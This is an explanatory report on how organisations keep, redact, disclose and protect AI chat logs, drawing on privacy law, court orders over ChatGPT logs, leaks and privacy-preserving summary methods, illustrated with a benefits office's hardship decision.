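Wen and Li then tried to protect 143 of the artificial interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the person. They first used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. Average accuracy across 12 set-ups fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Most of the useful clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time.

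Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and cut average accuracy to 34.2%, but at least one set-up still identified the person in 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and disregarded them. False details also defeat the purpose of keeping a trail to explain outputs. If someone changed the date or the reason for the missed appointment, the office could no longer rerun the assistant on the file it had read.

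A reader can also infer a good deal about people without knowing who they are. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then asked a model to guess these from the rest. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the users in India, but only 53% of those in Pakistan. It identified the gender of 89% of the men and 50% of the women, and recognised nobody over 45 as being in that age group. The model tended to label people who asked technical questions as men, and people who wrote fluent English as American. Anyone who used de-identified logs to profile staff would therefore reveal personal details about some of them and draw false conclusions about others.

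### Consent and the people participants mentioned

When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer's script for the general workforce included a promise that nothing would be "personally attributed" to participants, so some of them may reasonably have expected more protection.

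The possible harm is mostly professional. Some scientists admitted doubting their technical skills, and others described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might forbid. Some criticised colleagues, who took no part in the interview and did not consent to it. A reader who identifies the scientist may easily identify those colleagues from a list of co-authors.

### Leaks and staff review

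Companies have already exposed stored chats on a large scale. The phone app Chat & Ask AI passes users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google but stores the conversations itself. A badly configured database let an independent security researcher reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*. The messages included questions about suicide. DCOD's *Fuite massive* (2026) reports that more than half of the iPhone apps the researcher examined had a similar weakness.

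A second leak, at the Hong Kong service 302.ai, also exposed people who had never signed up for the service, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files* reports that the outlet's researchers found more than 144,000 chat logs in storage that anyone could open. Some contained birth dates and home addresses. Others came from the customer support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the researchers found the files in early August 2026 and that the company closed access about a month later. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied the files, but it is unclear how long the files had been open.

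In both cases, the leak came from an intermediary that kept its own copy of the chats, and the companies that made the models were not at fault. A benefits office that stores full trails creates another such copy and has to protect it at least as well as its case files.

Text can also leave a chatbot's website without a breach. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports that some of the 20 web chatbots tested with the question "pregnancy test near me" sent conversation text to outside tracking services.

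Providers' staff may read chats too. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the February 2026 policies and interfaces of the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five companies reserved the right to have people review conversations, but only Gemini's chat interface included a warning about this. A reviewed chat can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes it. The policies give no figure for how many chats people read, and review has legitimate uses, such as investigating abuse. Still, a user who deletes a conversation may wrongly assume that nobody can read it any more.

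### Whether people ask less when someone keeps a record

Recording may also change what people are willing to ask. Christakis lists self-censorship among the harms of uncertain confidentiality. Saha (2025) raises a similar concern in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, where the observer effect is people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching. The idea is plausible, but Christakis studied companies' policies rather than users' behaviour, and Saha's article is a commentary.

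Conversations in Karnam and colleagues' collection of donated chats averaged six turns, against 2.6 among similarly active users of WildChat. The WildChat users may have held back because others would see their chats, or they may have used the service for quick tasks. Mireshghallah and colleagues even suggest that WildChat may have attracted more sensitive requests than usual, so the comparison does not show whether people share less or more when they know others will see their chats.

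*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a laboratory study, comes closer to testing the effect. Ten people completed tasks with a chatbot. Without any warning, eight gave no sign of thinking about the sensitive details in their material. When a panel flagged such details, participants began to remove or disguise them, but made little effort to protect the others. A visible reminder can therefore change what people type, at least in a small group under observation. The study does not show whether participants would have dropped a question altogether.

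General awareness of how companies use chats seems to have less effect. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* who knew more about this were not reliably more cautious. Among Karnam and colleagues' donors, the share who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% early in the period to over 90%. Any worry these donors had about storage was not enough to reverse the trend.

Employees may react more strongly, because their own manager could read the logs. Li notes that people already tend to hide their use of AI at work. A caseworker who expects her manager to read her prompts might instead ask a chatbot on her own phone, which would take the applicant's details outside the office's control and leave no trail for an auditor.

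The office could test this by telling a random half of its caseworkers that managers may read their prompts, truthfully telling the rest that managers are not allowed to, and comparing what the two groups ask. The first group would be most likely to stop asking questions that admit doubt, such as whether one bank statement is enough to refuse someone, and those are the questions an auditor would most want to see.

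## Who may keep, demand and read a trail

The law partly determines whether the benefits office may store caseworkers' prompts and whether a manager may read them. Data protection law limits what the office keeps and for how long. But a court can order an organisation to preserve the same text and hand it over, and freedom-of-information law lets members of the public request a public body's records.

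### The hardship trail under the GDPR

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. In the hardship trail, this includes the woman's file and the assistant's conclusion that the evidence of her need is weak. Suppose the office is in the EU and keeps all seven entries "in case someone asks why".

The office needs a lawful basis, one of six grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. The woman's consent would hardly count, because she can't freely refuse an office whose money she needs. As a public authority, the office can't rely on "legitimate interests" for its official tasks, though companies often use that ground when their interests outweigh the person's own. That leaves its public task of deciding on payments, or a legal obligation to keep records. Each covers only the use of data that it makes necessary. If her bank statement shows a payment to a clinic,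 the trail may also reveal something about her health. The office then needs a further justification, such as social security law or the handling of a legal claim.

The office must also settle on a specific purpose before it collects the data. "To decide appeals against hardship decisions" is specific because it identifies who might ask, what they might want to know and when the office can stop waiting for them, whereas "in case someone asks why" leaves all three open. A specific purpose also restricts who may read the trail. If the office keeps the text for appeals, a manager can't search it to find out which caseworkers are slow unless the office shows that monitoring staff is compatible with the original purpose, or justifies the monitoring separately and tells the caseworkers.

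The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. "Adequate" matters too, though people who quote the rule usually stress the limit. Testing the note about 3 March requires the file as the assistant received it, so the GDPR allows the office to keep the full text for that purpose, unless its case-file program can already reproduce the same version.

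The clinic and the sister's loan are harder to decide on. Neither is relevant to the missed appointment, so the office might want to remove both from the trail. But the assistant read them, so an exact replay needs them. The office could have avoided this problem by giving the assistant only the totals from the bank statement, since the trail would then not have to include the other details.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. The office may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, so it has to work out a period for each purpose. A schedule for hardship decisions might look like this:

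| Purpose | What the office needs | When the need ends |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding an appeal | The file as the assistant read it, the prompt, the response and any reasoning | When the appeal is over, or the time limit passes without one |
| Testing a sample of refusals for irrelevant influences | Full text of the sampled cases | When the test is finished |
| Finding software faults | Times, versions and errors, with text only for reported failures | When engineers have fixed the fault |
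| Watching for changes in the refusal rate | Counts that identify nobody | No limit under the GDPR |
| "In case someone asks why" | Impossible to say | Never |

If applicants had three months to appeal, the office could delete the text after four months unless an appeal had arrived. The woman appealed after ten weeks, so her trail would still exist.

The office must protect the trail in proportion to the risk, which is considerable for a store of bank statements. It also remains responsible for copies that the provider holds on its behalf. It must be able to show that it meets all these conditions, and a written schedule with reasons will do that better than a larger archive.

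### Meeting a duty to log and a duty to minimise

Once it applies, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will be longer than the four months in the example. But the Act doesn't expressly require full text, so the office could delete the text after four months and keep the times, model versions, errors and file version numbers for six.

If the office relies on its legal obligation to log as the basis for storing data, that basis covers only the events the Act requires it to log. The office needs another reason, such as appeals, to store the full text.

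A provider that stores text to detect harmful recommendations should be able to explain why it needs every case rather than a sample of one in fifty. The duty to log conflicts with the duty to limit stored data mainly when an organisation assumes it must log everything.

### What the applicant can ask for

The woman can ask for a copy of her personal data. This would probably give her most of the trail, including what the assistant wrote about her, though the office may have to remove details about her sister. The right of access is separate from the right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so the office could give her all the data she is entitled to and still not explain its decision adequately.

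She may also want to know who has read her file. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a similar request from a Finnish bank's customer who also worked there, and held that people may learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. They generally have no right to the names of staff who acted on the organisation's instructions, unless they need those names to exercise their rights. A log of who opened the trail is therefore useful to the applicant as well as the auditor, even if she sees only part of it.

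If she asks the office to erase the trail, it can refuse for as long as it needs the text for its public task, a legal duty or a legal claim, such as her own appeal. Erasing it during the appeal would also be a poor choice for her, because the trail contains the best evidence that the missed appointment influenced the recommendation. Her sister has similar rights over the entry about the loan, but can't use them unless she knows the trail exists.

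### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit can force an organisation to keep logs it was scheduled to delete. In US courts, the parties to a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence and hand it over before trial, in a process called discovery. The largest dispute so far over AI logs arose from The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. Other news organisations joined the case, and the court combined it with cases brought by authors.

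The publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on millions of articles without permission. They also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, and they needed logs to support this claim. In May 2024 they asked for conversations related to their content. OpenAI kept most conversations by default but deleted some, including those that users asked it to delete.

At a hearing in January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether it could set aside the conversations that users had deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that its users had chosen deletion and that many privacy laws protect that choice. The publishers renewed their request, with figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of conversations. On 13 May, in *Order*, Wang (2025) directed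 OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, "whether such data might be deleted at a user's request" or because privacy law might require it. She cited the volume of deleted conversations and OpenAI's failure to say whether it would preserve them without an order.

Wang's reasoning is understandable, because nobody can restore a deleted conversation if it later turns out to matter. But the order still meant a serious loss of privacy for people outside the case. If someone had used OpenAI's own controls to delete a chat about an illness, the company now had to keep it. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, left the order in force in June, Law360 reported.

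The two sides later agreed to end it. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume ordinary deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The agreement gives no reason for the exception, but these places have strong rights to erasure. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to more than 80 web domains listed by the publishers, many of them news sites, wherever the requests came from.

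The episode shows deployers that a lawsuit against the company holding the text can override a promise to delete it after a fixed period. Even if the office in the example followed its own deletion schedule, a court order could require its provider to keep the same text for longer.

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

Preserving logs doesn't give the other side a right to read them, and the parties fought over access separately. OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where it can search only basic details such as the date. OpenAI said it would have to unpack billions of conversations to find every one that mentions The New York Times, so the parties agreed to work from a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million, but then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The publishers picked the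 conversations from a list of basic details, and OpenAI began to unpack and de-identify them.

In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample. OpenAI offered instead to search it for conversations related to their articles and hand over the results. The publishers refused, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations.

OpenAI (2025) asked Stein to overturn her order, arguing mainly that it was disproportionate. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant to their requests, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The rest came from people with no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI cited an earlier case in the same court about a weight-loss app, in which a judge had ordered a search for relevant chats instead of giving the plaintiffs the chats of 2,500 other users. It also cited an appeal ruling that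 limited the disclosure of wiretapped calls to the relevant ones.

OpenAI argued that de-identification was not enough. In 2006, AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and reporters from The New York Times identified one of them. If personal data was as common in the sample of 20 million conversations as in the chat histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, about seven million conversations would have contained some before de-identification.

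The publishers wanted everything partly for practical reasons. They objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy, and they cited speed and their experts' needs. OpenAI considered these mere conveniences. Wang gave a better reason. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports Wang's view that conversations can be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence even if they reproduce none of the publishers' articles. Fair use is an exception in US copyright law that depends partly on whether the new use harms the market for the original.

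Suppose a user asks ChatGPT what happened in yesterday's election and gets a good summary that doesn't name any newspaper. A search for "New York Times" would miss that conversation, but it might be a better example of lost readership than a copied paragraph. OpenAI might use thousands of conversations about recipes and homework to argue that people rarely use ChatGPT as a newspaper. Both sides would need a sample of ordinary use to make these arguments. But it isn't obvious that lawyers need to read 20 million conversations, since experts could count the types of question and examine a much smaller set.

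On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported that he ruled she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the logs' relevance. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, he rejected the comparison with wiretaps because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, whereas the people on the recorded calls didn't know anyone was listening. He considered three safeguards sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and restricting what the parties may do with the evidence through a protective order.

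A district judge overturns an order like this only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein's ruling means that Wang's choice was permissible, not that it was the best available. The safeguards together are also stronger than de-identification would be alone. The people identified from Anthropic's published interviews were exposed to anyone with a search engine, but only the parties' lawyers and experts can read these logs. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says that it has complied with the order and that its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data.

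### The 88 million earlier logs and the position now

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers probably value them because later logs could make copying look rarer than it had been. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, reported that the logs had only recently come to light and that the parties would discuss privacy protections at a confidential conference. Wang's order was short, with her reasons to follow.

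OpenAI has also sought the publishers' prompts. The Times's complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT answers that copied its articles, and OpenAI argues that the newspaper used manipulated prompts to get them. In March OpenAI asked Wang to make the publishers produce the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request is fair, because a copied paragraph proves that the system can produce it, but a reader needs the prompt to judge whether an ordinary user would ever see it.

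In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that for two years it hid its ability to search its training data and output logs for their articles, and that it destroyed millions of chat histories. They base this on the testimony of an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, but Crane-Newman reported in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* that the public version of the motion conceals what he admitted. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". If they are true, OpenAI could perhaps have found the relevant conversations much earlier, and the court might never have had to consider making it hand over millions of irrelevant ones.

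Moreno (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, that the penalties could include barring OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. This implies that OpenAI, which fought to keep the sample from the publishers, also wants to use it, presumably to show how rarely ChatGPT copies their work.

Both sides have since asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. He had not ruled as of 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The logs could matter even if he accepts that training is fair use, because they record outputs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training is probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

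Throughout this dispute, the parties have wanted the logs as evidence of what ChatGPT produced, how often and for what kind of request. Logs can provide good evidence of this because they contain the outputs themselves, so the parties can count copied paragraphs without knowing why the model wrote them.

### When a chat becomes evidence against its author

The ChatGPT users in the copyright case were not parties to it, but Bradley Heppner learned that his own chats could help the prosecution in the case against him. US prosecutors had charged Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million.

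After Heppner learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. He included information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that the documents were covered by attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice.

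In February, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled against Heppner in *Memorandum*, which seemed to be the first US decision on the question. Claude is not a lawyer, so the chats were not communications between client and lawyer. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found the purpose of the chats a closer question. Heppner said he had written them so that he could talk to his lawyers, but they had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sharing the chats with his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

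Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking and did not cover reports a defendant had written on his own initiative. He disagreed with a 2021 decision in which another judge in the same district took a broader view, so other courts may not follow him.

The agents found the documents in Heppner's home and did not need Anthropic's logs, so immediate deletion of every conversation by the provider would not have protected him from that search. A deletion policy might have affected the confidentiality argument, though, because Rakoff relied on the fact that Anthropic collected user data and reserved the right to disclose it.

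Rakoff also cited Stein's ruling on the 20 million logs, issued about six weeks earlier, for the view that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations that they voluntarily disclose and the company retains. That view appears to go further than Stein's reasoning required. Stein was comparing chats with secretly recorded calls, and he upheld the production of logs only with three safeguards in place. His ruling concerned anonymous conversations in a copyright case, but Rakoff used it to support reading one named man's chats in a criminal case.

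The decision is narrower than some commentary suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that the ruling does not mean that using AI for legal matters automatically waives privilege, because Rakoff applied ordinary principles to particular facts. He accepted that Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* adds that courts may treat business services differently if they promise confidentiality, and notes that another decision, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protected work prepared with AI.

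Suppose that the woman's appeal reaches a court with similar rules, and that a caseworker has meanwhile asked the assistant, "Did we get this one wrong?" If the caseworker asked out of worry, the woman's lawyer may be able to obtain the question and the answer. The office would have a better argument for withholding them if its own lawyer had told the caseworker to investigate. A court might be swayed by a written "yes", even though the answer would be poor evidence of why the assistant had recommended refusal, because models often can't explain their own outputs correctly.

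### A minister's ChatGPT history

A public body's prompts can become public even when nobody is suspected of anything. In January 2025, someone asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had said he used the chatbot in his work.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) refused the request on grounds of cost. Kyle's account mixed personal and official conversations, and only the official ones were subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Separating them in the format requested would have cost more than £600, the limit for a central government department, which corresponds to 24 hours of work. But the department said it could answer a request for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses that Kyle had made in his official role.

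New Scientist magazine obtained such records, and they appeared in the press that March. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what words such as "antimatter" and "quantum" meant, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*.

The release surprised people because ministers' search histories had stayed private. The New European's *Rats in a sack will this stop politicians from using AI* attributes the difference to earlier rulings that a search does not produce new information, whereas a chatbot writes an answer. That distinction is weaker now that search engines also write answers. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* gives Kyle's use of a government device as another reason. But the department's letter suggests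 that the device was not decisive, because the department asked whether the conversations concerned official business. That test would also apply to a minister who used a private account for government work.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates both data protection and freedom of information, clarified the position in May 2026. According to its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, if staff use AI for work, the prompts and output are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool stores past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. The ICO also tells authorities to move official information out of the AI tool into their own records system and set a suitable retention period. An authority can't withhold an AI's answer just because it's wrong, but it can explain its doubts to the person who made the request.

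The Act applies to information that an authority holds when the request arrives and does not require it to keep every chat. An authority that deletes drafts on a regular schedule has none to release if a request arrives later. Destroying records after a request to avoid releasing them is a criminal offence. The retention schedule therefore determines much of what the public can later see, which is a reason to publish it.

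### Public understanding, candour and other people's privacy

Kyle's records showed what the minister had asked ChatGPT and how it had answered. If he had repeated its explanation of small businesses' reluctance in a speech, a reader could have compared the speech with the answer. The records could not show whether an answer changed his mind, or whether he had already heard the same view from officials.

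Disclosure can also discourage ministers from asking basic questions. A minister who doesn't know what "quantum" means should look it up, and ridiculing one who does gives the next a reason to stay ignorant or use a phone that the department can't search. The Freedom of Information Act partly allows for this. Authorities can withhold material about how policy is developed, or material whose release would inhibit frank advice, if the public interest in withholding it is greater. Applying these exemptions to every idle question would make the guidance meaningless. It seems reasonable to protect a half-formed question while a policy is under discussion and release it once the government has decided.

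The system prompt may be the most useful thing for the benefits office to publish. It contains nobody's personal data and affects every applicant. A charity reading it could learn that nobody had told the assistant to ask for missing bank statements. The office might reasonably hold back a passage about detecting fraud. A journalist who asked for the woman's trail should not see her bank payments or her sister's loan, even with the names removed. The journalist could instead ask how many refusals the office had tested for irrelevant influences and what it found.

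## Ways of keeping less or limiting access

The office could tell a journalist how many refusals it had tested without exposing any applicant. It could also protect applicants by keeping less than the full text of every case in its own records, or by letting fewer people read those records. How much it would lose by doing so depends on which of the four questions it still needs to answer.

### Records without text

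A usage log would still record which caseworker used the assistant, the time, and the versions of the model and the woman's file, but not what the caseworker typed or what the assistant wrote.

The office might still be able to test the note about 3 March. It can rebuild nearly all of the input if it can restore that version of the file and caseworkers use a standard prompt that the office also keeps, but not if caseworkers write their own prompts.

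A usage log is still personal data. Anyone who reads it learns that the woman applied for hardship help, and a manager can use it to monitor caseworkers. But a leak would not reveal her bank payments.

### Deleting early

Short retention means automatically deleting the logged text after a fixed number of days, which limits how much a leak can expose. An office that logs 100 records a day holds 3,000 if it deletes them after 30 days and 36,500 if it deletes them after a year. Short retention does not protect the people whose records are still stored when a leak happens.

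Until the deletion date, the office can investigate as if it kept everything. If it runs counterfactual tests on a sample of refusals before then, it can delete the text and keep only the counts. But it has to guess in advance which details to test. If nobody thought in March to test the effect of missed appointments, the counts will not help with an appeal about them in May.

### Keeping full text for selected cases

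The office could instead keep full trails only for decisions with serious consequences, such as refusals, or only for cases that lead to a complaint. To keep trails for complaints, it would have to hold every trail until people have had time to complain. Keeping trails only for refusals avoids this, but an auditor looking for a pattern also needs approvals for comparison.

Suppose the office decides 1,000 applications, with these invented results:

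| Applicant | Refused | Approved | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an appointment | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Missed none | 240 | 560 | 30% |

An auditor with only the 360 refusals would find a missed appointment in a third of them, but could not tell whether that share was high. If the office also kept a random one in twenty of the approvals, she would have 32 more trails, of which about four would mention a missed appointment. Multiplying by 20 would give her an estimate of 80 such approvals, and she could then calculate the difference in refusal rates. The estimate would be rough, and people who miss appointments may also send in weaker evidence, so the difference would give her something to test but would not prove that the assistant counted missed appointments against people.

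Storing only selected logs greatly reduces the number of people whose text the office keeps. But most of the people whose text it still keeps are those it has turned down, and their files are likely to describe debts, illnesses and family trouble.

### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter masks personal details

Redaction keeps the text but removes or masks the personal details in it. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds such details so that other software can mask them. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the office would not have to send its files to another company.

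OpenAI (2026) lists eight categories that the filter looks for: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, account numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone, and secrets such as passwords. The filter labels each token in a document instead of generating text as a chatbot does. It calculates 33 scores per token, one for "not personal" and four for each category, because a token can begin a detail, continue it, end it or be the whole of it. It then chooses the sequence of labels with the best total score, excluding impossible sequences such as an address that ends before it begins. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less.

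Recall and precision describe the filter's accuracy. Recall is the share of personal tokens it finds, and precision is the share of the tokens it flags that are personal.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark in several languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Legal and medical questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, after extra training on 10% of that dataset's training examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |

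For every 1,000 personal tokens in a set of documents, a filter with the general benchmark's error rates would miss 20 and wrongly mask about 63 other tokens. At the rates for legal and medical questions, it would miss 205 and wrongly mask about 1,125. The legal and medical rates make the filter look worse than it is, because that dataset counts only details about the person asking the question as personal. Masking other people's names was therefore counted as an error, although the benefits office would want those names masked. The extra training partly taught the filter the dataset's own rules about what counts as personal.

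The filter's recall depends heavily on the surrounding words. In artificial English examples, recall for names was 89% when the name stood alone and 99% when a phrase introduced it. For dates it rose from 22% to 89%, but for addresses only from 21% to 41%. Bank statements consist mostly of entries without such phrases.

Some sensitive details fit none of the eight categories. The woman's payment to a clinic is one example, unless the entry includes an account number or a private person's name. OpenAI does not present the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and advises extra caution in government work, where missing a detail can expose someone and masking too much can remove context that auditors need.

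### What masking does to a counterfactual test

In OpenAI's example of a masked email, the filter replaces a product launch date with a placeholder, even though such a date hardly identifies anyone. It might well do the same to "3 March".

Suppose the woman applied on 4 March, and the assistant took an appointment missed the day before as a sign that she was in no hurry. Once the date is gone, the model can't make that connection. The office might then get these invented numbers of refusals per 100 runs:

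| Version of the file | With the note | Without the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the assistant read it | 71 | 22 | 49 |
| Masked | 40 | 25 | 15 |

If the office kept only the masked version, it would tell the woman that the note had made a modest difference. It could not discover the mistake, because it would no longer have the unmasked file, which produced a larger difference.

Replacing personal details with stand-ins preserves more information than blanking them out. The office could move every date by the same number of days, which keeps the gap between the appointment and the application. Invented names are riskier because a name alone can change a model's decisions, as the résumé experiment showed. The office could also keep a separate table linking each stand-in to the original, so that it could restore the text for an appeal. That would preserve all the evidence but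 also all the personal data, whose protection would depend on who could open the table.

Masking details before the assistant reads the file is better, where possible. The masked text is then the model's actual input, so a replay can use exactly the same text. The office couldn't mask every date, because the assistant has to work out whether a bill is overdue, but it could mask names and account numbers, which should make no difference to whether somebody can pay for electricity.

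### Group-level summaries

An organisation can also study thousands of conversations without any person reading them. Anthropic introduced a system for this in 2024 called Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, used it to study about 250,000 conversations each.

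1. Software draws a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude reads each one and answers a fixed list of questions that the researchers have written, such as what task the user is working on.
3. Software counts the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It converts each written answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together, and sorts them into groups.
4. Claude writes a name and a short description for each group.
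5. Software merges or drops groups with too few conversations or users.
6. Anthropic's staff check each description before the outside researchers receive it.

The sorting uses a standard method called k-means. The software places a chosen number of centres among the answers. It then assigns each answer to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

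The benefits office could use a model to check whether each refusal recommendation relied on anything outside the hardship rules. If 60 of 400 refusals cited a missed appointment, the office would have found a possible tendency that nobody had thought to look for. The office would then need counterfactual tests on many files to confirm the tendency, because the check covers only stated reasons. The result would not help the woman find out why she was refused.

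The wording of the questions also affects what the office finds. A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might answer that a user dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. The office should therefore allow "nothing notable" as an answer. Claude also tends to describe groups of conversations in alarming terms, such as calling ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, so Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is.

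### Attacks on summaries

Before releasing the three groups' results, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because Claude's description included distinctive wording from that software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

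Readers can also work out a hidden small count by subtraction. If a table of 100 conversations reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, readers can tell that one showed high frustration, even if the software hid that category for being too small. A reader who knew that a colleague was in the group, and knew everyone else's frustration levels, could then work out the colleague's.

A more active attacker can plant conversations. Suppose the system reports only groups with at least 20 users. The attacker opens 19 accounts and writes conversations that closely resemble what the target probably discussed. If the system groups these with the target's conversation, the target's is the only real one in the group, and the reported description may reveal something from it. *Cliopatra* (2026) demonstrates this kind of attack on Clio-style summaries, using artificial medical chats.

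Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it announces a sample's dates only afterwards and selects conversations at random. This is a good argument for a very large service. If a sample included one conversation in 1,000, the target's conversation would probably not be in it, and the attacker would need to plant about 19,000 conversations to get 19 selected. The Imperial researchers worked from finished results, so their failure to identify anyone doesn't show whether planting would work. The benefits office would be easier to attack if it summarised every case, because a caseworker could enter invented applications.

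Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds however many conversations an attacker plants. A method M satisfies it if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, including the woman's case can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely as without it.

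The office can meet this standard for a count by adding random noise. Suppose 60 refusals mention a missed appointment. If no applicant can change that count by more than one, the office can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is 2 here. The published number would then be within six of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of six hardly matters for a count of 60, but it would make a count of three useless.

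Descriptions are harder to protect, because nobody can add noise to a sentence. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, adds the protection earlier. It uses differentially private methods to group conversations and choose keywords for each group, and a language model then writes the description from the keywords alone. The privacy guarantee necessarily hides patterns that appear in only a few conversations, which an engineer looking for a rare fault may want to see.

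### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' cloud services. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

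Anthropic's reason for storing the text was to detect misuse. An attacker can spread an operation over many requests that each look harmless, so a system that checks each request separately and then deletes it may miss the attack. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in limited circumstances, for example when automated systems flagged it, and a log that the reviewers could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

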